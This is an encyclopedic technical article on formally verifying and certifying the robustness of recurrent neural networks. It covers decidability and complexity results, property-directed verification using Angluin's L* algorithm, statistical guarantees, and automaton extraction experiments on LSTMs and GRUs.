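# Formal verification and robustness certification of recurrent neural networks

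## Recurrent networks, the properties checked and the limits of proof

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time, such as a word, a slice of audio or a sensor reading. It keeps a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates at each step. Engineers use RNNs to recognise speech, classify text, forecast prices and control machines whose sensors detect only part of their surroundings. Formal verification attempts to prove that a system meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers, including untested ones. Robustness certification is the branch of formal verification that deals with small changes to an input. For example, a network that recognises a spoken digit should still recognise it when the recording gets slightly noisier.

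Most verification tools are built for feedforward networks, which map one input of fixed size to one output. Recurrent networks are harder to verify because they apply the same weights at every step, a change to an early element passes through every later state, and the sequence can be any length. The unlimited length matters most, because an algorithm can always answer a large class of questions, if slowly, when the length is fixed, but no algorithm can do so for the same class across all lengths at once.

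### The recurrent update

The simplest RNN computes

$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ the hidden state, $W_h$ and $W_x$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a bias vector and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. Common choices for $\sigma$ are tanh, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and ReLU, which is $\max(0,z)$. An output layer turns the hidden state into scores. Training chooses the weights; verification starts afterwards and takes them as they are.

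Consider one hidden unit with ReLU, $W_h = 0.5$, $W_x = 1$, $b = -0.2$ and $h_0 = 0$. Let the score be $y = h_2 - 0.5$, and let a positive score mean that the network accepts. On the sequence (1, 0.4) the two steps are

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 0.5\cdot 0 + 1 - 0.2) = 0.8$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\ 0.5\cdot 0.8 + 0.4 - 0.2) = 0.6$$

so $y = 0.1$ and the network accepts. Substituting the first line into the second leaves a single formula with no recurrence in it:

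$$y = \max(0,\ 0.5\max(0,\ x_1 - 0.2) + x_2 - 0.2) - 0.5$$

Unrolling copies the recurrent layer once per time step, with the same weights in each copy. The result is an ordinary feedforward network for sequences of one fixed length. Its size grows with that length, so a recurrent network with 100 hidden units becomes one with 5,000 when unrolled for 50 steps. Sequences of 51 steps need a new unrolled network.

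Many of the networks in the verification literature are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM carries a memory cell $c_t$ beside the hidden state and controls it through gates. Writing $s$ for the sigmoid and $\odot$ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate:

$$i_t = s(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \quad f_t = s(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \quad o_t = s(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
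$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes to the hidden state. Each gate multiplies the quantity it controls, and these products are the awkward part for a verifier because both factors vary with the input.

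### Four properties

An RNN that reads symbols from a finite alphabet and answers yes or no defines a language $L(R)$, the set of all strings it accepts. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, check language inclusion, $L(R) \subseteq L(A)$, where the specification $A$ accepts exactly the strings the network may accept. $A$ is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves from state to state as it reads symbols and accepts if it ends in a designated one. Their example is a network that recognises valid XML documents. No finite automaton can describe valid XML completely, because tags nest to any depth, so they ask for inclusion rather than equality. An automaton can still check that some closing tag follows every opening tag, and a network that accepts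 a document failing this check has made a mistake. Swapping yes and no in both the network and the specification turns the same check into a search for strings the network wrongly rejects.

Local robustness means that the classification of an input stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of that input. For numerical inputs the neighbourhood is usually a box, in which every coordinate at every time step may move by at most a perturbation radius ρ. In the two-step example, the worst case lowers both inputs by ρ. This reduces $h_1$ to $0.8 - \rho$ and $h_2$ to $0.6 - 1.5\rho$, and the score stays positive as long as ρ is below about 0.067, so any smaller value is a certified radius. At ρ = 0.1, the sequence (0.9, 0.3) scores −0.05 and is a counterexample. For text and other symbols, the natural measure is an edit distance. Hamming distance counts substituted symbols, while Levenshtein distance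 also counts insertions and deletions. Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that the strings within a fixed edit distance of a regular set (a set some finite automaton recognises) also form a regular set, so robustness to edits is a case of language inclusion.

Controllers are usually required to be safe over a time horizon. Given a set of starting conditions, an unsafe region and a number of steps $T$, the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from those starting conditions, must avoid the unsafe region at each step up to $T$. In this setting, the network's output affects its next input. It is also debatable which hidden states verification should consider. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that a box around the hidden states contains combinations of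 values that no real history of observations could produce, so a reported violation may concern a situation the agent never encounters.

Sensitivity is how far the output can move per unit of change in an input. In the example, a change in $x_2$ passes to the score in full, while a change in $x_1$ is halved because it goes through $W_h = 0.5$ once. A change ten steps back would be multiplied by about a thousandth, or by as much as about a thousand if $W_h$ were 2. Dividing the score by a bound on the total sensitivity gives a robustness radius, which here is $0.1 / 1.5 \approx 0.067$, the same value found above.

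### Proof, statistical guarantee, and a test that found nothing

Papers use "verified" for results of different strength. A proof covers every input in the stated set, including inputs of probability zero. A statistical guarantee (ε, γ) means that, with confidence at least 1−γ, violations have probability below ε under a stated sampling distribution. A test or an attack that finds no violation shows only that this search failed, and does not quantify what it missed. A violation found by a test is conclusive, because anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input.

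A statistical guarantee depends on the distribution from which the strings are sampled. In Khmelnitsky and colleagues' basic statistical check, the program draws $\ln(2/\gamma)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the specification automaton rejects. For ε = γ = 0.05, that is 738 strings. Before adding each letter, their sampler ends the string with fixed probability $p$. With $p = 0.1$, the average length is 9, and a string of 100 letters or more turns up about three times in 100,000. A network could therefore violate the specification on every string that long and still satisfy the guarantee. Property-directed verification (PDV), which learns an automaton from the network's answers and checks it against the specification, gives the same type of guarantee when it finds no violation. Marzari and Marchesini instead use sampling to estimate what share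 of hidden states leads to an undesired action, to within a stated error and with a stated confidence. Such an estimate is more informative when the true share is known not to be zero.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Most verifiers that can handle recurrent networks of more than trivial size are sound but incomplete, because they replace the reachable set with a larger, simpler one. Suppose two hidden units always hold the same value, somewhere between 0.75 and 0.85, and the score is their difference plus 0.05. The score is then always 0.05. But a verifier that stores only an interval for each unit must allow for 0.75 in one and 0.85 in the other, so it computes a lowest possible score of −0.05 and cannot certify that the score is positive. Linear relaxation, which encloses each nonlinear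 function between a lower and an upper linear bound, preserves more of the relationship between units but can fail in the same way.

A verifier returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose to prove the property, or when a complete verifier runs out of time. This result is not evidence of a violation. If a tool certifies 60% of a test set, the remaining 40% is a mixture of inputs where the property fails and inputs where it holds but the tool could not prove it. Soundness also depends on the arithmetic, because a proof about real numbers does not automatically cover a program that rounds.

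### At a fixed length: decidable and hard

For a fixed sequence length, unrolling reduces the question to one about a feedforward network. If the activations are ReLU, an algorithm can always answer it. Bollig (2026) shows this in *Verification of Neural Networks* by translating the network into linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities over the reals. A unit with input $z$ and output $y$ becomes the statement "either $z \le 0$ and $y = 0$, or $z > 0$ and $y = z$". Choosing one side for each unit leaves a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming solves quickly. But ten hidden units over 30 steps require 300 choices, which give up to $2^{300}$ combinations, although bounds on $z$ often remove a choice by showing that the unit stays on one side for the whole input range.

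The problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, so nobody expects to remove the exponential worst case. The proof Bollig presents encodes 3SAT, the standard problem of satisfying a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃". The network's inputs $r_1, r_2, \dots$ stand for the variables. The expression $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - r_1 - r_2 - r_3)$ equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - r) - 0.5$ is zero only when $r$ is exactly 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when the clause outputs can sum to the number of clauses while the second expression is zero for every variable. These expressions need only one layer of ReLU units with a linear output, which is an RNN that has run for a single step. The problem is therefore hard even without recurrence, and longer sequences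 make it harder.

These results depend on ReLU being piecewise linear. Bollig shows that deciding general logical statements about networks that may use sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's open problem of whether real arithmetic with an exponential function is decidable. An LSTM at fixed length is built from exponentials, sums and products, so there is no known sound and complete procedure for verifying LSTMs exactly without further assumptions.

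One way around this difficulty is to tolerate a small error. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a version of the problem where the answer must be "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the bad region and "no" if every input keeps it more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. For tanh, sigmoid and other common smooth activations, this version is NP-complete too, even in networks six units wide. The theorem covers ordinary units with those activations but not the gate products of an LSTM.

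Quantitative questions are no easier than yes-or-no ones. Bournez and colleagues show that approximating the worst output of a ReLU network to within a fixed error is NP-hard. Marzari and Marchesini show that computing the exact share of feasible hidden states that cause a violation is #P-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for problems that count solutions.

### At any length: undecidable

In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that RNNs with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealisation of a computer with unlimited memory. The central trick is to store a stack of bits in one hidden unit. Write the bits as digits in base 4, with 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes

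$$x = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{3}{64} = 0.859375$$

If the top bit is 0, $x$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2; if it is 1, $x$ is at least 3/4. Because of the gap between these ranges, clipping $4x - 2$ to the range from 0 to 1 gives the top bit exactly. In base 2 there would be no gap, and a continuous function could not read the first digit. Removing the top bit means multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit: $4 \times 0.859375 - 3 = 0.4375$, which is the code for 0, 1. Pushing a bit means adding the new digit to $x$ and dividing the sum by 4. Two such stacks, one for each side of the reading head, can represent a Turing machine's tape. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that building the network from the machine takes only polynomial time. A program that could predict whether such a network ever reaches a given state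 would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

The theorem assumes conditions that most networks do not meet. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) lists arbitrary finite precision and an unbounded number of recurrent steps, whereas networks in practice take one step per input symbol. The type of weight also matters. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), recurrent networks with integer weights are essentially equivalent to finite automata. One might reasonably hope that a network that reads a string once and then answers avoids the problem.

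Bollig proves that, with exact arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every RNN with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output whether it accepts at least one string. The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which move between states at random with fixed probabilities for each letter. The RNN's hidden state stores the probability that the automaton is in each of its states. The automaton is first arranged so that all transitions into a given state have the same letter. At each step, the network subtracts 1 from every unit whose state has a different letter from the current one, so that ReLU sets the unit to zero.

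Bollig's example has four states, the first two for the letter α and the others for β, and the run starts in the first. When the network reads α, the sums are (1/3, 2/3, −1, 0), which ReLU turns into (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0). When it then reads β, the result is (0, 0, 2/3, 1/3). States one and three are accepting, so the probability of acceptance is 1/3 after α and 2/3 after αβ. With a threshold of 1/2, the network rejects the first string and accepts the second. Whether a probabilistic automaton has any string above a threshold was already known to be undecidable, so it is also undecidable whether an RNN of this kind accepts any string.

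Language inclusion is also undecidable. If the specification automaton accepts nothing, inclusion holds exactly when the network accepts nothing, so a general procedure for inclusion would decide the undecidable question of whether a network accepts any string. A verifier can still prove inclusion for a particular network, and many do. If a violating string exists, trying all strings in order of length will eventually find it. But no method can confirm the absence of violations for every network that has none.

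### Longer bounds, and finite precision

Two recent papers cover cases between one fixed length and all lengths. Bournez and colleagues repeatedly apply a single ReLU network, four units wide, to its own output, which amounts to an RNN that receives no input after its starting state. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) ask whether any input makes a state-space model accept. State-space models are a newer family of sequence models in which the state update is linear in the previous state and nonlinear operations come after the update. In the table, PSPACE means solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential time for checking. The entries for a bound written in binary and for fixed precision concern diagonal models, in which each coordinate of the state has its own multiplier, which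 may depend on the current input.

| Restriction | State-space models (Alsmann and Lange) | Iterated ReLU network (Bournez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, exact arithmetic | undecidable | undecidable |
| Any length, precision growing with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | – |
| Length bound in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length bound in binary | PSPACE-hard, within NEXP | NEXP-complete |
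| Any length, fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete | – |

Unary and binary are two ways to write the bound in the problem's input. A bound of a million steps takes a million symbols in unary, so the time needed to simulate those steps is modest relative to the length of the input. In binary the same bound takes only 20 digits, so the simulation time is exponential in the length of the input.

The iterated-network result also fixes a weakness in the older constructions, which behave correctly only on exact base-4 encodings. These encodings are scattered points with zero total volume, whereas verification covers a whole box of inputs. A continuous function can map a box into the set of valid encodings only by sending the whole box to a single point. Bournez and colleagues therefore use one of the four coordinates as a flag, which rises above zero as soon as the simulation reads an invalid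 digit and never comes back down. The target region requires a flag of zero, so invalid inputs cannot produce a false match. The limits of proof therefore apply even to narrow networks, although the repeated block is deep and its depth grows with the machine it simulates.

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, which removes the undecidability. Alsmann and Lange argue that a model with $L$ layers, $d$ coordinates per layer and $b$ bits per number has finitely many joint states, so it must repeat one on a long enough input. Cutting out the stretch between the repeats leaves a shorter input with the same answer, so if the model accepts any string, it accepts one of length at most $2^{2Ldb}$. By the same reasoning, every RNN on a computer is a finite automaton, but this is of little direct use. An RNN with 64 hidden units at 32 bits each has up to $2^{2048}$ states, and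 for diagonal state-space models six bits of precision already suffice for PSPACE-hardness. Undecidability returns if the precision can grow even slowly, because counting up to $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits and two counters are enough to simulate any computer.

It is less clear how much of this applies to trained networks. In the simulation by Bournez and colleagues, every tape movement multiplies a coordinate and any error in it by 4, so a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ exceeds 1 after 27 movements. A network whose update never increases the distance between two states could not perform this multiplication. Bournez and colleagues believe that bounded-time verification becomes easier for such networks, but list the question as open.

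## Checking an LSTM against a rule by learning an automaton

A network stored in a computer is a finite automaton with far too many states to examine, but a much smaller automaton may accept nearly the same language. Property-directed verification (PDV) learns such a surrogate automaton by running the network on chosen strings, and compares each version with the specification as it goes. PDV dates from 2020, and *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, tested it on LSTMs. The method uses only the network's yes-or-no outputs, not its weights, so it works unchanged on any recurrent architecture. It can prove that a network breaks a rule, but can give only a statistical guarantee that a network follows one.

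Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis published black-box checking in 2002, before the idea was applied to neural networks. Their method learns a model of a system from its inputs and outputs, checks the model against a specification, and replays any violation on the real system. According to *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023), the advantage is that the model guides the testing, whereas purely random testing relies on chance to find an input that fails.

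### Angluin's algorithm

PDV builds its surrogate with $L^*$, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. $L^*$ learns a deterministic finite automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the language. If it does not, the answer must include a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

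Running the trained network on a string answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because comparing an RNN with an automaton over all strings is undecidable in general. Every method in this section therefore replaces the equivalence query with a weaker check.

$L^*$ records the answers in a table. Each row stands for a prefix, each column for a continuation, and the entry shows whether the network accepts the prefix followed by the continuation. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because the network accepts one and rejects the other when the same continuation is added. $L^*$ puts prefixes with equal rows in the same state until it finds evidence that they differ.

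The table is closed when adding any letter to a listed prefix produces a row that is already in the table. Every state then has a destination for every letter, and $L^*$ can build a hypothesis automaton. Its states are the distinct rows, it starts in the row of the empty string, and it accepts in the states whose prefixes the network accepts. If the hypothesis misclassifies a string, $L^*$ takes a new continuation from that string to split one of the states, then fills in the table again.

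If the language is regular and every answer is correct, $L^*$ finds the smallest automaton for the language in a polynomial number of steps. An RNN's language may not be regular, however, and nobody can answer the equivalence queries exactly.

### One run of the loop

Suppose a network has learned, with one flaw, the rule that a string of `a`s and `b`s must never contain two `b`s in a row. It rejects after a double `b`, but two consecutive `a`s then return its hidden state to where it started, so it accepts `bbaa`. PDV has to find this error from the network's outputs.

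The table starts with the empty string as its only prefix and its only continuation. The network accepts the empty string, `a` and `b`, so all the rows are equal. The first hypothesis therefore has a single state and accepts every string.

PDV now checks whether the specification accepts every string that the hypothesis accepts. It runs the two automata side by side and searches the reachable pairs of states for one in which the hypothesis accepts and the specification rejects. There are finitely many pairs, so the search always ends, and searching in order of length gives a shortest offending string, here `bb`. PDV then runs the network on `bb`, and the network correctly rejects it. The mistake is therefore in the hypothesis, so PDV passes `bb` to $L^*$. The continuation `b` now separates the prefix `b` from the empty string, and the completed table gives a three-state hypothesis that happens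 to be identical to the specification.

This time the inclusion check succeeds. What remains is to find out whether the network accepts anything that the hypothesis rejects, and for this PDV draws random strings. Say it draws `abbaa`, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The string already breaks the rule, but the published algorithm does not report it and passes it to $L^*$ instead. The hypothesis had put `bb` and `bba` in the same state. Adding `a` separates them, because the network rejects `bba` and accepts `bbaa`. The table now has four distinct rows:

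| Prefix | Nothing added | `b` added | `a` added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| `b` | accept | reject | accept |
| `bb` | reject | reject | reject |
| `bba` | reject | reject | accept |

The new hypothesis fails the inclusion check, and the shortest string that violates inclusion is `bbaa`. The network also accepts this string when run on it, so PDV stops and returns `bbaa` as a counterexample. Here, using $L^*$ gives a counterexample only one letter shorter than the random string, but for larger networks the difference can be around a hundred letters.

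### What the two answers guarantee

A counterexample from PDV needs no statistics, because PDV has already replayed it on the network.

The other answer, "property satisfied", depends on a short argument in which $R$ is the network, $H$ is the last hypothesis and $A$ is the specification.

1. The inclusion check is exact, so $A$ accepts every string that $H$ accepts.
2. Take any violation, meaning a string that $R$ accepts and $A$ rejects. By step 1, $H$ must reject it as well. Every violation is therefore a string that $R$ accepts and $H$ rejects, which is the kind of string the random test looks for.
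3. The probability of drawing a violation is therefore no larger than the probability of drawing a string that $R$ accepts and $H$ rejects.
4. Suppose the latter probability is ε or more. Then $m$ independent draws all miss such strings with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Once $m$ reaches $\ln(1/\gamma)/\varepsilon$, this is at most γ.

A network whose violations have probability ε or more can thus pass a single test with probability at most γ.

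The argument holds even if $H$ accepts any number of strings that the network rejects, as long as the specification allows them, so $H$ need not equal $R$. A coarse automaton with a few states often suffices, which is the main reason to use the specification during learning instead of learning the network's language first.

### How many strings to draw

Khmelnitsky and colleagues set ε = γ = 0.0005 in their main experiment. The sample size for their basic statistical check comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed frequency can stray from the true one. At these settings it is

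$$\frac{\ln 4000}{2 \times 0.0005^2} \approx 16.6 \text{ million}$$

Inside PDV they use a different formula, which goes back to Angluin. If there have been $n$ equivalence tests so far, the next one draws

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} + (n+1)\ln 2\right)$$

strings. For the first test $n = 0$, which gives about 16,600, a thousand times fewer. The gap is so wide because Hoeffding's inequality covers the harder task of estimating a frequency that could be anything, to within ε on either side. PDV only has to rule out a frequency of ε or more after seeing no failures at all, and step 4 does that with far fewer draws.

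The formula includes a term that grows with $n$ because PDV repeats the test. PDV stops the first time a test passes, so each new hypothesis adds another chance that an unlucky sample will make it accept a bad one. If each test had a risk of 0.0005, the combined risk over two hundred tests could reach 10%. Under the growing formula, the first test wrongly passes with probability at most γ/2, the next with at most γ/4, then γ/8, and the sum never exceeds γ however many tests PDV runs. The increase in sample size is modest. Each test needs about 1,390 more strings than the one before, so the tenth draws roughly 29,000 and the hundredth roughly 154,000.

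The published proof of the theorem applies the confidence level only to the last test. With a fixed sample size, this would not account for the repeated tests, so the guarantee needs the formula that increases the sample size with each test, even though the paper presents it as an optimisation.

### Results on 138 specifications

To compare methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated random automata with up to 30 states over five letters, trained an LSTM on each, and kept the networks with training accuracy above 95%. They made each specification by turning some of the original automaton's rejecting states into accepting ones, so that it allowed more strings than the network was supposed to accept. This gave 30 networks and 138 specifications.

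PDV was compared with two other methods. Statistical model checking, or plain sampling, uses the basic statistical check alone. Extraction followed by model checking learns an automaton for the network's whole language and only then checks it against the specification. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

| Method | Average time | Specifications with a violation found | Average length of counterexample | Average membership queries |
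|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDV | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |
| Plain sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then model checking | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |

Extraction followed by model checking performed poorly because it spent time on details of the network that were irrelevant to the specification. Its automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for PDV. Its basic version also lacks the replay step, so a counterexample may come from a flaw in the automaton rather than in the network.

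The comparison between PDV and plain sampling is less clear-cut. Plain sampling found violations in at least 13 specifications where PDV found none. PDV averaged 21 seconds per run, or about 2,900 seconds over all 138 runs, so at most four runs can have reached the ten-minute limit. In at least nine cases, PDV must therefore have reported "property satisfied" for a network that violates its specification. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows violations with a probability below one in 2,000, but such cases are common in practice, making up at least nine of the 29 runs in which PDV found nothing.

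The two methods also used different sample sizes. PDV and extraction used the growing formula, while plain sampling kept the Hoeffding formula and could search up to 16.6 million strings. By step 4 of the argument above, plain sampling would have given the same guarantee after about 15,200 strings without a violation. Stopping there would have made it faster, but it would probably have missed some of its 122 violations. The different search limits therefore explain part of the difference in both time and violations found.

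PDV's advantage of shorter counterexamples does not depend on this. Random sampling does nothing to shorten a string once the sampler has set its length, whereas PDV finds its counterexample by searching through pairs of states in two small automata. An engineer can read a string of 11 letters and form an idea of what went wrong, which is much harder with 111.

The networks were also allowed up to 5% training error, and at least 122 of the 138 specifications had a violation. The experiment is therefore a good test of finding errors, but it provides little evidence of how PDV performs on networks that are nearly always correct.

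### Where the test strings come from

The theorem does not specify a sampling distribution, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried three ways of drawing strings for PDV's inclusion test. They ran these tests on a slower machine with a 300-second limit, so the times are not comparable with those above.

Random sampling, with uniformly chosen letters, found 94 violations and took 89 seconds on average. Sampling from the hypothesis automaton draws some strings that the hypothesis accepts and some that it rejects, using an algorithm by Olivier Bernardi and Omer Giménez for drawing random strings from a regular language. This strategy performed best of the three, finding 109 violations in 38 seconds. The remaining strategy searches the tree of all strings and prioritizes those for which the network's output is close to 0.5, its threshold for accepting. It found only 30 violations and took 177 seconds.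 Khmelnitsky and colleagues attribute this to their scoring function, which did not direct the search towards likely mistakes.

The strategy that is better at finding errors gives a weaker guarantee when it finds none. With random sampling, ε refers to a distribution that the user fixes in advance. When strings are sampled from the hypothesis, the distribution depends on the last automaton $L^*$ produced, and the draws are not independent because the implementation avoids repeating strings. The guided search does not draw at random in the theorem's sense, so the theorem does not cover it.

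### From one counterexample to a faulty loop

Because PDV also produces an automaton, it can check whether a misclassified string is an isolated error or part of a pattern. In one experiment, PDV returned the counterexample `abcee`, and the letters `abce` formed a loop in the hypothesis automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues then ran the network on `abce` repeated $n$ times and followed by `e`, for every $n$ from 1 to 100, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings.

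They automated the procedure with a program that combines the hypothesis with the specification and looks for loops in the combined automaton at each point along the counterexample. For each loop, the program makes 100 strings by inserting the loop 1 to 100 times, then runs the network on them. If more than 20 of the strings are violations, it reports a faulty loop, which the paper calls a "faulty flow". It found one for 81 of PDV's 109 counterexamples.

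The automaton suggests the loop, but the network's own outputs confirm it, so every violation in the pattern is real. The threshold is lenient, since a loop counts as faulty even if the network classifies 79 of the 100 strings correctly. The procedure also does not prove that the error continues beyond 100 repetitions. The output is most useful as a debugging hint. In the two-letter example, it would suggest that `bbaa` remains a violation however many `a`s follow, which would mean the network permanently loses the information about the double `b`.

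### Seven networks for contact tracing

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data, using the SocioPatterns project's records of people's meetings in places such as a hospital, a high school and a conference. They trained seven LSTMs to accept the sequences of people along which an infection could pass, which requires the meetings to happen in the right order. Average test accuracy was 99%. The specification ignored the times and required only that each person had met the next one at some point.

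All seven networks violated the specification. PDV took 0.41 seconds on average, plain sampling 0.48, and extraction followed by model checking 656. PDV's surrogate automata had two states each, compared with an average of 124 for extraction.

Every PDV counterexample was two letters long and named a pair of people who never met but whom the network accepts as a contact. The counterexamples from plain sampling had a median length of three letters. Their average was about 13, mostly because one was 71 letters long. On these networks, plain sampling did nearly as well as PDV.

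How much these violations matter is debatable. The networks do break the rule as written, but the training paths had lengths between 5 and 15, so the two-letter counterexamples are not evidence of errors at the lengths the networks were built for. Only two of the seven strings found by plain sampling fall within that range. The specification is also much weaker than the task, because a network whose output did not depend on the order of meetings could still satisfy it.

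### Using the hidden states to find disagreements

PDV treats the network as a black box. The earlier method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) also learns with $L^*$, but it answers each equivalence query by comparing the hypothesis with a rough map of the network's hidden states.

The map divides the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region that covers the whole space. The program follows the network and the hypothesis through the same strings and checks for two kinds of conflict. If the two classify a string differently, the program passes that string to $L^*$ as a counterexample.

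The other conflict arises when two strings lead to the same region of the map but to different states of the hypothesis. $L^*$ always proposes the smallest automaton, so some continuation must lead from one of these states to acceptance and from the other to rejection. The program appends this continuation to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network classifies either result differently from the hypothesis, the program has found a counterexample. If both classifications match, the two hidden states behave differently and the region is too coarse, so the program splits it with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with the widest possible margin on each side.

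Each split adds one region, however many units the network has, except the first, which is deliberately finer so that the extraction does not stop too early with a tiny automaton. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles had proposed cutting every coordinate into equal intervals. Even two intervals per coordinate give $2^{50}$ regions for a network with 50 hidden values. When Weiss and colleagues tried this on their networks, it often produced more than 60,000 states and was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. Their own method extracted small, accurate automata from the same networks within 30 seconds.

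The gain over random testing was largest for languages in which acceptable strings are rare. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) to recognise balanced parentheses scattered among letters. No finite automaton can recognise this language at every nesting depth, and each counterexample let $L^*$ extend its automaton by one level. In 400 seconds, random testing reached depth 2 and the map of hidden states reached depth 8. The map also exposed an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly.

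An LSTM trained on simple email addresses made worse mistakes, despite scoring 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the program found that the network accepted `5x.nem` and two other strings with no @ sign. Random testing found no errors in 400 seconds. Another LSTM had to recognise strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters. After 9.5 seconds $L^*$ proposed the correct automaton for this language, and a less thorough check might have accepted it as matching the network. The program continued for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepts `aca11`, which lacks the digits 2 to 5. This network had also scored 100% on its training and test sets.

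These examples show a weakness in PDV's guarantee. The email alphabet has 38 characters, so only about one uniformly random string in two million ends in `.net`. Suppose PDV checked the email network against the rule that every address contains an @ sign. If the network rejects the empty string and all single characters, as it should, the first hypothesis rejects everything and passes the inclusion check trivially. PDV would then draw about 16,600 random strings, very likely find that the network rejects them all, and report "property satisfied". The report would be correct under the theorem, because violations are that rare among uniformly random strings. Weiss and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the program one accepted and one rejected string at the start. PDV's users could do the same, or could draw test strings from a distribution that resembles real addresses.

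Even when the map of hidden states agrees with the hypothesis, the network may disagree with both. In one run the program accepted an automaton with two states for a network trained on a language that needs five. Extraction also breaks down on networks that have learned something complicated. For the email network, the automaton had 134 states when the refinement timed out, and it classified the training strings little better than chance. It would be useless as a stand-in for the network in verification, although the errors found along the way were real. The extended version, *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022), treats a large automaton for a simple target language as a sign that the network has failed to generalise.

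### Learning only the errors

PDV learns an approximation of everything the network accepts. In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine instead learn the set of violations directly, meaning the strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids. To answer a membership query, the program runs the network on the string and checks the string against the rule.

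If the learned automaton accepts nothing, the probability of a violation has a proven upper bound, much as in PDV. If it accepts at least one string, the network certainly violates the rule. This is because $L^*$ can make a state accepting only if the table contains a prefix that leads there and has itself received the answer yes, and that prefix is a real violation. The rest of the automaton then approximately describes the errors, which PDV does only in part, through its faulty loops.

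This approach also allows rules that are not finite automata. A program that can check one string at a time is enough, so the rule could require balanced parentheses to any depth. PDV cannot use such a rule, because its inclusion check compares two finite automata.

The drawback appears when errors are rare. If none of the shortest strings is a violation, the first hypothesis is empty, and only a random draw can produce the first violation. PDV can sometimes find a violation without a lucky draw, because its hypothesis generalises from strings the network accepts, both correctly and incorrectly, and the inclusion check uses that hypothesis to produce candidate violations to replay on the network. None of these papers runs both methods on the same networks, so it is not known how often this matters.

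### Other surrogates

Later work has mostly changed the extraction method or the kind of model it produces. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, keep the structure of Weiss and colleagues' method but divide the hidden states with flat boundaries, which require less computation than support vector machines. Their equivalence check covers strings up to the greatest length in the training set, so it would miss an error that appears only in longer strings. They aim to produce an automaton that people can interpret, and the reduction in computation would benefit verification only if the automaton stayed accurate beyond the training lengths.

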